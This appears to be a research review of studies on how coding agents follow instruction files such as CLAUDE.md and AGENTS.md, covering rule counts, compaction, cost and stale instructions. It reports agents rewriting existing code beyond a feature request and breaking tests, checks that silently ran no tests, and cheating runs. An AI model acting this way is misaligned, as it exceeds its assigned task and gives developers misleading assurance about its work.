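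Experiments outside coding do find that a rule's position affects compliance, but the direction of the effect depends on the model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), most models followed constraints more reliably when they were near the start of a list, while Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, fell by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and did not detectably change for Claude Sonnet 5.

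### The number of rules

Models follow a smaller share of their rules as the number of rules grows. In IFScale, a 2025 benchmark that Kutomanov describes, 20 models had to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them.

Estimates of how many rules a model can follow at once vary widely. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that 15 models broke down at five or six constraints, while *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* reports a distinct drop beyond 15 constraints. Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, on rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. It still got 95% of the replacements right with 37 or 38 rules. Differences in the type of rule probably explain much of this spread, since performance on structural constraints degraded twice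 as fast as on word-choice constraints in the study of 15 models.

Eliav shows the decline in a fairly recent model. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as an exact closing sentence, a word count, and words to use or avoid. A program checked every rule. These are the shares of essays that kept all of them:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
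| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Some of that fall is expected because more rules give the model more chances to break one. A model that keeps each rule 99.4% of the time, independently of the others, will keep all of them in 94% of essays with ten rules, 79% with 40 and 62% with 80. Sonnet 5 kept all ten rules in 94% of essays, but all 40 in only 24% and all 80 in none of 160. So it must also have become less reliable on each rule. If we again assume independence, 24% at 40 rules implies that it kept each rule about 96.5% of the time, which is more than five times the error rate at ten rules.

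The decline is more striking because the extra rules were mostly easier ones about single words. But 80 rules about words compete for space in one short essay. The rules in an instruction file mostly don't compete like this, and many won't apply to a given task.

In the closest test with a coding agent, McMillan found no harm from a longer file. McMillan varied the length of `CLAUDE.md`, using the sort of content found in real files. Compliance with the `// @tracked` rule was 60.0% at 25 lines, 65.2% at 100, 67.7% at 250 and 64.0% at 500, and the statistical analysis favoured "no effect" by about ten to one. But McMillan scored only that one rule, and an agent might follow one prominent rule equally well in a long file while breaking more of the others.

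If long lists of rules do overload an agent, a tool could show it only the rules that apply to the task, but the tool would miss some of them. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns developers' corrections into rules and picks the relevant ones for each new task. As its library grew from 47 rules to 497, the share of relevant rules that it picked fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. The agent never receives the rules that the system misses, so reducing overload this way creates a specification gap.

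### Long contexts and long sessions

A model can't follow a rule that it can't find in its context. Eliav also tested whether models could recall single facts from an invented encyclopedia of up to 512,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). All five models were almost perfect up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000, Sonnet 5 answered between 67% and 87% of the questions correctly, depending on how the text was formatted. Coding sessions can get this long. Models probably follow rules less reliably than these scores suggest, because they have to apply a rule whenever it is relevant, without a question prompting them to look for it.

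The length of the context may matter less than how long ago the rule appeared in it. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The constraints concerned style and format, and a language model judged the answers. With one constraint from the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three constraints added one after another, it fell by 63%. But when the user replaced the constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even 40 turns into the conversation. It then fell again, often faster than before.

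McMillan saw a similar pattern within coding sessions, where each further function the agent wrote was associated with 5.6% lower odds of including the `// @tracked` comment. An agent that starts with an 80% chance of compliance has odds of 4 to 1 (the chance of compliance divided by the chance of failure). Ten functions later, the odds would be 4 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance of compliance.

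That average covers very different tasks. Compliance did not decline steadily when the agent added a login system, but it fell steeply when the agent built an analytics dashboard. In the dashboard's component files, compliance was 98% over the first three functions, 66% over the next twelve and 14% after that, while compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. Overall compliance also differed greatly by task. It was 84.4% for a single button and 45.1% for reworking a sidebar, the only task that mainly changed existing code.

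In an even longer session, the rule may disappear from the context when the harness has the model summarise the conversation, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what these summaries leave out. In one experiment, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original's source code. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.9, because each new summary builds on the last. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5, though all three models now have successors.

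The researchers also extracted 269 constraints from 44 real Claude Code sessions and checked whether the next summary kept them:

| Kind of constraint | Lost in the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model's summary keeps what the model needs to continue, and it can continue without a record of what it must not touch. Task scores can't reveal that a rule has been lost. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, they barely changed whether compaction began early or late. The study did not show that losing a rule made agents break it, because the cheating in its runs had begun before the first summary.

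When an agent breaks a rule after such a loss, the rule is no longer in its context, so the cause is a specification gap that arose during the task. The violation can be mistaken for the model ignoring the rule, because the developer's statement of it is still in the session log.

### What better wording could fix

Vague rules are the easiest to improve. Yang and colleagues also tried a general reminder to comply with the project's AI policy, which worked less well than quoting the exact rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its involvement in 37% of runs with the reminder, no more often than without help, and in 77% with the quotation. GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 31% of runs with the reminder and 60% with the quotation. With about 30 runs in each condition, small differences may be due to chance, but the gain from the exact text is large for both models.

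Clearer wording can probably also reduce failures caused by defaults and by conflicts between instructions. Zhu, Xu and colleagues wrote explicit rules, worded to take precedence over the existing code, that worked in nearly every run. For the accounting package, "add a public method to `Account` if none fits" is better than "respect the architecture" because it gives the agent an alternative to reading `_entries`. If a skill description contradicts that rule, the developer should correct the skill, and until then the project file is the stronger place for the rule. Nobody has tested how many of Harness-IF's against-default failures clearer wording would prevent.

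Rewording the rules does little to help when there are too many of them. Eliav presented the same rules as Markdown, plain text, prose and a table, and in every format all five models wrote few or no perfect essays once there were 80 rules. A maintainer who wants an agent to follow each rule more reliably has to delete some rules or load them only when they apply.

Wording also doesn't easily explain why an agent adds `// @tracked` to its first three functions and leaves it out of the twentieth, since the agent had the same sentence throughout and had already followed it. Repeating the rule is more promising. Kutomanov describes a 2024 experiment with conversations about images in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found a similar limit to what the initial prompt can do when agents extend their own code over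 many rounds. Better prompts reduced the initial structural erosion of the code by up to 62.3%, but the code still got worse from round to round.

The wording of a rule makes no difference once compaction has removed it. The summarising prompt in Salle and colleagues' experiments already included an instruction to keep constraints, and the models dropped them anyway. A developer who types "don't touch `_entries`" into a long Claude Code session would do better to put the rule in the root `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness rereads after each compaction.

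## Do instruction files improve an agent's work?

A rule in the root `CLAUDE.md` survives compaction, but the model has to read the whole file in every session, even when none of its rules apply. Three studies from 2026 compared agents' work on the same tasks with and without an instruction file. They mainly measured whether agents finished the task or how much time and text they used, so the results are limited evidence about project constraints.

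### Task success with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of harness and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 Mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Newer models have since replaced all four models.

The researchers tested the agents on two sets of tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 issues from 11 popular Python projects. None of these projects had an instruction file, so the researchers had each agent generate one with its harness's built-in command for creating them. The researchers built the second set themselves from 138 tasks in 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had already committed an instruction file, averaging 641 words. On this second set, they compared agents working with no file, a generated file and the developers' file.

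| Model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated file | New tasks, no file | New tasks, generated file | New tasks, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Compared with having no file, generated files lowered task success by an average of 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by an average of 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically significant. If the developers' files had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in five. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, by about 4 points.

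The first version of the paper, from February 2026, gave different figures, and many people still quote it, so numbers cited elsewhere may not match these.

A smaller study from July 2026 used newer models and ran every task three times in each condition. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, took 17 tasks from three Python projects and gave all of them to Codex with GPT-5.5 and 15 of them to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to both models. The agents had no file, the full `AGENTS.md` in their context from the start, or a folder of notes that they could read on demand. These are the success rates over 288 runs:

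| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file always loaded | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes read on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

For Claude Code, the difference between having a file and having none is one run out of 45. But the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a difference of 10 points would take 120–200 tasks. The notes were also 10 to 18 times as long as `AGENTS.md` in two of the three projects, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of reading on demand.

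### What the agents did with the files

The files had little effect on success but clearly changed how the agents worked. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. Part of this gap may come from the projects themselves, since a file that mentions `uv` usually belongs to a project that uses it. But the files also affected tool use, since agents used such tools more often with a file than without one on the same tasks.

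Agents with an instruction file also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code. GPT-5.2 produced 14–22% more reasoning tokens, the text that a model writes while working out what to do. This extra work raised the cost of a task. With generated files, the increase was 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. The paper's average costs imply an increase of about 19% with the developers' files. GPT-5.2 accounts for much of the increase, as its costs rose by 40–50% on the new tasks, compared with 16% or less for the other models.

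Testing seems to have accounted for much of the extra cost. When the researchers removed the testing section from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success.

Many of the files also contained an overview of the repository, meant to help an agent navigate it. Eight of the 12 developers' files had one, as did nearly all the files that Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 generated. To test whether this helped, Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the original developer's fix had changed. Agents with an instruction file took no fewer steps. GPT-5.1 Mini took significantly more, because it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already loaded it.

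Overviews probably add little because agents can find the same information elsewhere in the repository. When the researchers deleted all the other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average for the three pairings they tested. Research on skills is consistent with this explanation. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skill files and found that the improvement came mainly from rules that named a command or path missing from the old version. An instruction to use `uv` is such a rule.

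### Did the agents lack knowledge or skill?

Khatri explains the lack of improvement differently, arguing that the agents failed because they lacked implementation skill, not knowledge about the repository. This is based on a reading of near misses, runs that failed only one to four of the hidden tests. In one, an agent working on the compiler opshin built the whole optimisation that the task asked for but introduced a bug that no sentence in `AGENTS.md` would have prevented.

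Two of the other cases are less clear. One task, in a Firebase SDK, needed code that refreshes an authentication token proactively, but the agent wrote code that retries after a failure. In the other, the agent knew that it had to reject certain arguments but implemented the check incorrectly, and Khatri says it lacked the "exact behavioral specification". A developer might have settled either point in a sentence or two, so both could count as specification gaps, although those sentences would belong in the request rather than in a general guide to the project.

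Khatri reran these two tasks 36 times, and the projects' real instruction files never turned a failure into a pass. On the token task, Claude Code passed two of three runs without a file, one with the full file and none with the notes. The general guidance in these files didn't help, but Khatri leaves open whether a file written to supply a specific missing fact would.

### Why one study found savings and another found extra cost

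Lulla, Zhang and colleagues measured time and tokens in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) and got nearly the opposite result on cost. They had Codex with gpt-5.2-codex, which OpenAI has since replaced, recreate 124 merged pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without each project's `AGENTS.md`.

| Measure per task | Without the file | With the file | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median runtime | 98.57 s | 70.34 s | −28.64% |
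| Mean runtime | 162.94 s | 129.91 s | −20.27% |
| Median output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.58% |
| Mean output tokens | 5,745 | 4,591 | −20.08% |
| Median input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | +3.41% |
| Mean input tokens | 353,010 | 318,652 | −9.73% |

Some of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. Lulla and colleagues' main results concern runtime and output tokens, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues measured total cost, including input. Most of the input in these runs was cached, meaning that the provider had already processed it and charges less for it. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as an uncached input token, and an output token costs eight times as much, the mean cost in Lulla and colleagues' study falls by about 14%, while the medians suggest almost no change for a typical task. Under these assumptions, cost falls less than runtime does, but it doesn't rise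 by 19%.

The choice of model explains even less. Khatri describes one study as testing Codex and the other as testing Claude, but Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex with GPT-5.2, and its cost rose the most of the four agent-model pairings. With the developers' files, it produced 20% more reasoning tokens, while the closely related model in Lulla and colleagues' study produced about 20% fewer output tokens.

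Task size is another possible explanation. Lulla and colleagues used only pull requests that changed at most 100 lines in at most five files, while fixes in Gloaguen and colleagues' new tasks averaged 119 lines and ran up to 1,973. Generated files also raised costs on SWE-bench Lite, where each reference fix touches a single file, so small tasks alone don't guarantee a saving. But nobody has tried one study's developer-written files on the other's tasks.

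The faster agents may also have done less work. Lulla and colleagues inspected 50 outputs by hand to make sure that the agent had made real, relevant changes, but they did not run tests on the code. Their inspection would not reveal whether the agent had skipped its own tests or missed an edge case.

The contents of the files seem the most promising explanation, particularly their instructions about testing. The `AGENTS.md` in opshin warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. In Khatri's runs, Claude Code started the full suite 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average runtime fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. That comparison covers only five tasks and isn't statistically significant, but a warning about a slow suite could plausibly lead an agent to run it less often. A file that tells the agent to run every test before finishing would have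 the opposite effect. With only 10 or 12 repositories in a study, a few such lines could determine whether instruction files appear to save money or waste it. Codex with GPT-5.5 showed no effect. It made about 32 tool calls under all three of Khatri's conditions, and its runtime varied by less than 4%.

### What a success score leaves out

None of the three studies checked whether the finished code followed the project's rules. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write new tests for their 138 tasks and told it not to rely on internal details such as variables or hidden helper functions. They then loosened the tests for 25 tasks by hand because those tests required too close a match to the original developer's solution. Any working solution should therefore pass, which makes the tests a fair measure of task success.

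It also means that the measure can't detect whether an agent followed a rule like "use only the public methods of `Account`". Suppose the monthly statement were one of the tasks and the rule were in `AGENTS.md`. Without the file, the agent reads `_entries` in a single expression and passes. With the file, it adds a public method to `account.py`, writes a test for the method, builds the statement on it and also passes. The second run takes more steps and costs more for the same score, so the file would seem only to add expense, even though the agent did what the maintainers intended.

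The researchers also prepared the tasks in a way that closed many specification gaps before the agent started work, which left less for an instruction file to contribute. Many of the original pull requests were too vague to test, and some had no description, so both Gloaguen and colleagues and Lulla and colleagues had a model that could see the original fix write fuller task descriptions. For new features, Gloaguen and colleagues' version included a precise specification of the behaviour.

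Such rewriting can have a large effect. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench issues in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8% and Qwen3's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that wrote the new descriptions had seen the fixes, so the descriptions may have contained some hints, but the gains were still far larger than any effect of an instruction file in the study.

Generated files don't do much better with vague requests, however. With the original SWE-bench descriptions, they lowered GPT-5.2's success by 2 points and raised Qwen3's by 2. Khatri gave agents unedited pull request descriptions and found no gain from files written by developers either. The case for instruction files therefore rests mostly on compliance, which these experiments didn't score.

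Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents follow the files well, but they base this on the use of tools such as `uv`, which help an agent get its work done. Their result may not extend to rules that the task gives the agent no reason to follow. In the study by Voria and colleagues, real commits complied with their instruction files only 59.8% of the time on average. In the Flask experiments by Zhu, Xu and colleagues, however, a clear written rule raised the number of working, compliant solutions from 0 to 59 out of 60. Larger samples won't settle the matter if they are scored only by pass ratio, as in *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which compares 3,920 pairs of runs with and without a skill.

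### The same guidance can lower one score and raise the other

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether a repair works and whether it meets a project constraint. The researchers collected constraints from real code reviews, such as a demand in the Pydantic project that a new feature leave an existing public format unchanged, and built 303 repair tasks in 75 Python repositories around constraints of this kind. Each task has one set of tests for the requested repair and another for the constraint. In one task, the program had to raise an error for unsupported data types, and the constraint was that the error message must name the type.

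Four models attempted every task twice, once with the constraint in their instructions and once without it. The numbers below are solutions out of 303:

| Model | Working, constraint omitted | Working, constraint given | Working and compliant, constraint omitted | Working and compliant, constraint given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 229 | 227 | 125 | 160 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 212 | 202 | 115 | 130 |
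| GPT-5.4-mini | 217 | 187 | 110 | 120 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 28 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 706 | 644 | 360 | 423 |

With the guidance, the share of solutions that both worked and kept the constraint rose from 30% to 35% on the same tasks, but the share that worked fell from 58% to 53%. The guidance would therefore look harmful on a benchmark that scored only task success. Missing information explains only some of the violations, since 221 of the 644 working solutions broke a constraint that the model had been given.

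The exact rates don't apply to ordinary work. He and colleagues deliberately built tasks in which a natural repair breaks the constraint, and each model made only one attempt per condition. The models also received a single relevant constraint with the request, which is easier to notice than a line in a long instruction file. Every constraint had to be checkable by a test, so the rule about `_entries` would not have qualified.

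*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers design constraints that tests can't easily check. Its benchmark links 495 issues to 1,787 constraints from past code reviews, and three language models vote on whether a solution follows them. In one Django task, the code was supposed to catch only `BlockingIOError`, but agents caught a much broader class of errors.

The researchers measured the association between passing the tests and following the constraints using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was at most 0.12 for any agent. Mistakes by the judging models could have hidden some association, since their verdicts matched human experts' only about 81% of the time. Still, as in ANCHOR, a passing test suite was very weak evidence that an agent had followed the constraints.

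Yu and colleagues then showed agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their first attempt. With Sonnet 4.5, the share of issues with a violation fell from 37.15% to 30.80%, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 39.92% to 35.27%. Task success slipped for every model tested except GPT-5. This trade-off resembles the one in SWE-Gate, though all these models now have successors.

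An agent can break some rules without leaving a trace in the finished code. In the contribution-rule benchmark by Dang and colleagues, 50.3% of violations occurred before the agent packaged its final commit, for example when it ran the tests in a way the project didn't allow.

### Is a rule worth its cost if it never changes success?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still conclude that most instruction files aren't worth having, because if the software works either way, a team is paying extra on every task to satisfy a preference. Dang and colleagues give an example that fits this argument. Django's guidelines require `assertIs(x, True)` in tests of Boolean values, because `assertTrue(x)` also accepts other values, such as the number 1. An agent broke the rule by writing `assertTrue(all(...))`. But Python's `all()` returns only `True` or `False`, so the two forms would have behaved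 identically there, and changing the code would only have improved consistency.

However, the direct cost is usually small. With the developers' files, the average cost of a task for Sonnet 4.5 rose from $1.15 to $1.30. If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, the extra 15 cents equals nine seconds of review, so a file that prevents one two-minute correction in every 13 tasks would cover its cost. Guidance can cost more, though. Wang and colleagues found that loading the body of a skill raised an agent's token use by 50% on average.

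A more serious drawback is that guidance can make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise complete, though how often depends on the model. In SWE-Gate, GPT-5.5 gained 35 compliant solutions from the guidance and lost two working ones, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 10 and lost 30. A team using the smaller model might reasonably prefer to leave out a minor constraint and correct the code in review.

The sceptic's argument is weakest for rules whose benefit comes later. The rule about `_entries`, for example, helps only when the maintainers change how `Account` stores its entries, so a benchmark that runs its tests at delivery can't measure that benefit. None of these studies followed the code long enough to show whether the typical rule in an instruction file prevents later trouble.

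Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting handwritten ones to necessary instructions that the README doesn't already contain, such as specific conventions. By that standard, the accounting package's `AGENTS.md` should keep the rule about public methods and drop any description of what is in `accounts/` and `reports/`, unless the project has no other documentation.

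## What does an agent do when the instruction file and the code disagree?

Even an instruction file trimmed to the essentials can become wrong when the code changes. Suppose the accounting package's `AGENTS.md` contains the line "build reports from `Account._entries`", written when `Account` offered nothing better. The maintainers have since added `entries_in()` and moved every report to it, but nobody updated the file. The line is now a stale instruction, meaning one that was true of the code when it was written but no longer is. An agent writing a new report starts with the old line in its context and finds the current practice as soon as it opens another report.

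### How a file falls behind the code

Many of these files get little maintenance. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 196 company repositories that had adopted AI configuration files and found that 73.8% of the files were never modified after their first commit. That figure includes settings and reusable commands as well as instruction files, and the observation period was only about 14 months. Popular open-source projects seem to update their instructions more often. Ghimire and Damian report that in Zarzycki's census, about four in five sets of instructions had changed since their creation.

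An untouched file may still be correct, so other studies have looked for actual errors. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing documentation checker on the instruction files of 356 repositories. It flagged at least one reference to code that had since disappeared in 23.0% of the repositories. The median affected repository had a single flag, and only 1.27% of all the references the checker could verify had gone stale. The true share of affected repositories could be higher or lower than 23.0%, because only 32 of the 50 flags they inspected were clearly genuine and the checker missed anything developers had added to a file after its first version.

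Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 statements that named an existing file or folder. Within a median of 1.7 months, 2.6% had become wrong. Developers fixed 61% of those, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended, so a path that isn't corrected in that commit tends to stay wrong. These studies cover names and paths, which a program can look up, but not outdated conventions, which are harder to check.

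Large, active projects have the same problem. Xu and Wu found that after Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React interface library, a skill file still listed version 18 and advised against React 19 patterns for 13 days. In OpenAI's own Codex repository, for 24 days after a document was deleted, an `AGENTS.md` file still contained an instruction to update it. Both errors were fixed only because a maintainer noticed them.

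### Forty projects with an outdated file

For their main experiment, published in October 2026, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. To write the feature, the agent had to choose between two conventions four or five times, for example between `print()` and Python's logging module. The existing code always used one convention, the instruction file specified the other, and the request mentioned neither.

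There were 16 kinds of choice, and each appeared about equally often in both directions. For example, the file specified `print()` and the code used logging in some projects, and the reverse was true in others, so a model's general preference for logging could not favour either the file or the code overall. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

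In half of the 320 runs, the researchers instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. They added this instruction as one sentence in the developer's personal instruction file, which the harness loads in every project.

| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
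|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the 720 choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. With it, 91.4% matched the code.

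Claude Code usually followed the instruction file even when it noticed that the code conflicted with it. It named the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, and 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. In one reply, it listed four existing modules and complained that they "go against CLAUDE.md", so it took the code to be wrong.

Codex CLI sometimes acted on the same assumption. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files, although it had been asked only to add a feature. After the researchers restored the original tests, 17 of these runs failed them. No other runs in the experiment had test failures. In one project, the agent replaced an enumeration called `Column` with plain text constants because `AGENTS.md` specified them, and the tests could no longer import `Column`.

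For choices about money and configuration, however, Claude Code followed the instruction file less than half the time. An agent that ignored the file and always wrote its preferred version would match the file in about half of the projects, so the file may have had little influence on these two kinds of choice.

Even so, 90.1% is well above the 70.1% of constraints the best agent followed in ANCHOR. The rules here were easier to follow because there were few of them and they concerned code the agent had to write anyway. Agents seem to apply rules this easy whether or not they are still correct.

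### A written standard against working code

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found that agents followed the instruction file every time it disagreed with the code. They wrote ten engineering rules into a file called `STYLE.md` and put working code that broke either four or all ten of them in the same repository. They ran 39 trials with three models in one harness and with a second, differently built harness. Xu and Wu credit the study with being the first to show this. Newer models have appeared since it came out in August 2026.

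In the basic version, the document recommended good practice, such as storing money as whole cents, and the code did the opposite. The agents followed the document, but they might have chosen good practice without it. So the researchers put the good practice in the code and the bad practice in the document. The agents still followed the document, storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, and recording times without a time zone.

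A further comparison, with ten trials per condition and 3,385 decisions in total, measured what a bad standard costs:

| What the agent had | Decisions made the better way |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the good code | 100% |
| The good code alone | 33% |
| A standard that demanded the worse practice | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. That holds for a file like theirs, which was wrong on every contested point. A real file usually has a few stale lines among many correct ones, so deleting the whole file would remove the correct lines too. The case for deleting only the stale lines is stronger, and correcting them is better still.

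### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu explain the agents' behavior by the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the file above the code because the file is delivered in a user message and the code arrives as tool output. Based on this ranking, they correctly predicted that agents would follow a stale file even after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction to prefer the code would reverse the outcome.

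The added sentence caused the reversal, since nothing else differed between the conditions. The experiment also rules out the explanation that Claude Code hadn't noticed the conflict. This is less clear for Codex CLI because the sentence combined two instructions, and having to list every inconsistency may have made the agent compare the file with the code more carefully than it otherwise would.

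But Xu and Wu never varied how the file or the code reached the model, so they can't show that the route made the difference. Other explanations lead to the same two predictions. One is that "Use `print()` for progress messages" states what new code should do, whereas a module that uses logging shows only what somebody once did. Another is that the agent receives the file before it has opened any code.

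The harness may also pressure the agent to follow the instruction file. Claude Code introduces the file with an emphatic demand for obedience. Xu and Wu argue that this can't be why agents follow the file, because Codex CLI puts no such text around it and followed it even more often. However, a change to the general Codex prompt, *prompt to read AGENTS.md files*, includes the line that the agent "must obey" any `AGENTS.md` covering a file it edits. If the version Xu and Wu tested still had this line, both harnesses told the agent to obey, Claude Code in the text around the file and Codex CLI in its general prompt.

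Two other experiments suggest that the route is not the whole explanation. Harnesses don't normally load `STYLE.md`, and the tasks in Mohammadi and colleagues' comparison told the agent to reread it, so its text presumably arrived as tool output, just as the code did. The agents still preferred it to the code. This doesn't refute the hierarchy, because a user who tells an agent to read a standard gives it some authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading was decisive.

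In the other experiment, from the Flask study by Zhu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 ignored an example of text identifiers in the task description but followed a written rule in the same place. Both ranked as user messages, so high rank alone was not enough to make the model follow the text. It seems to matter at least as much that the text states a requirement and, in this study, that it also claimed priority over the existing code.

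A cleaner test would put the same outdated line in `CLAUDE.md` in some runs and in a code comment in others. If the hierarchy is the main cause, agents should follow the comment much less often.

The distinction between statements and examples also helps reconcile these findings with how readily agents copy code. In the Flask service, agents copied the existing files almost without exception when no rule opposed them, but followed a rule worded to take precedence over those files. Xu and Wu's stale lines had no such wording, and agents still followed them nearly as often.

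Existing code therefore guides agents mainly where no written statement covers the choice, and how well it guides them varies. The agents in the Flask service copied existing code almost perfectly, but they had been told to match a single detail. Mohammadi and colleagues' agents had to infer ten conventions in each of twelve tasks, and with the good code alone they chose the better practice only 33% of the time.

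### Outdated paths and commands

An outdated convention usually still works, since `print()` runs in a project that has moved to logging, but an outdated path points to something that is no longer there. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (November 2026), Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues studied three instruction-file lines with outdated paths from active open-source repositories. The first was a command for running tests that had moved to another folder. The second gave the old location of a piece of code, and the third was a procedure for adding a component that placed the new code in a folder that no longer existed. After the lines went stale, maintainers edited the files 2, 13 and 4 times respectively, but left the lines in each time.

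The researchers planted 22 small bugs and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix them in Claude Code, 732 runs in all. The instruction file contained the stale line, a corrected line or no such line. They counted the runs in which the agent tried to use the old path:

| What the line described | Stale line left in | Line deleted | Line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
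| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Whether the agent used the line depended largely on the task. Every fix to the code behind the test command ended with running those tests, so nearly every agent used the command. In the project with the outdated code location, no task required that file and no agent looked for it. The line about the procedure influenced agents most when the bug report was vague, because it gave them a place to start. But Sonnet also searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs where the report named the function's current module.

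Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had, so old paths did almost no harm to task success. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 recovered, typically within two tool calls and mostly by searching the repository.

The process was less reassuring. The outdated test command found no tests and returned an error, but the agents had piped its output through a second command that kept only a few lines, so the shell reported that second command's success instead. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. Sonnet also averaged 7.8 tool calls per run, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct, though the difference is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers could not detect extra effort in the other cases.

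Developers would usually not have learned about the stale line from the agents' replies. Only 21 of the 133 runs mentioned the mismatch in the final reply, and none of those replies suggested correcting the file. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The agents were told only to fix a bug, so this shows what they do by default, not what they would do if asked. In Xu and Wu's projects, the same model, Sonnet 5.5, in the same harness reported the conflict almost every time. One possible reason is that a conflict over conventions is still visible in the finished code, whereas an agent that has found the right folder no longer has a problem to report.

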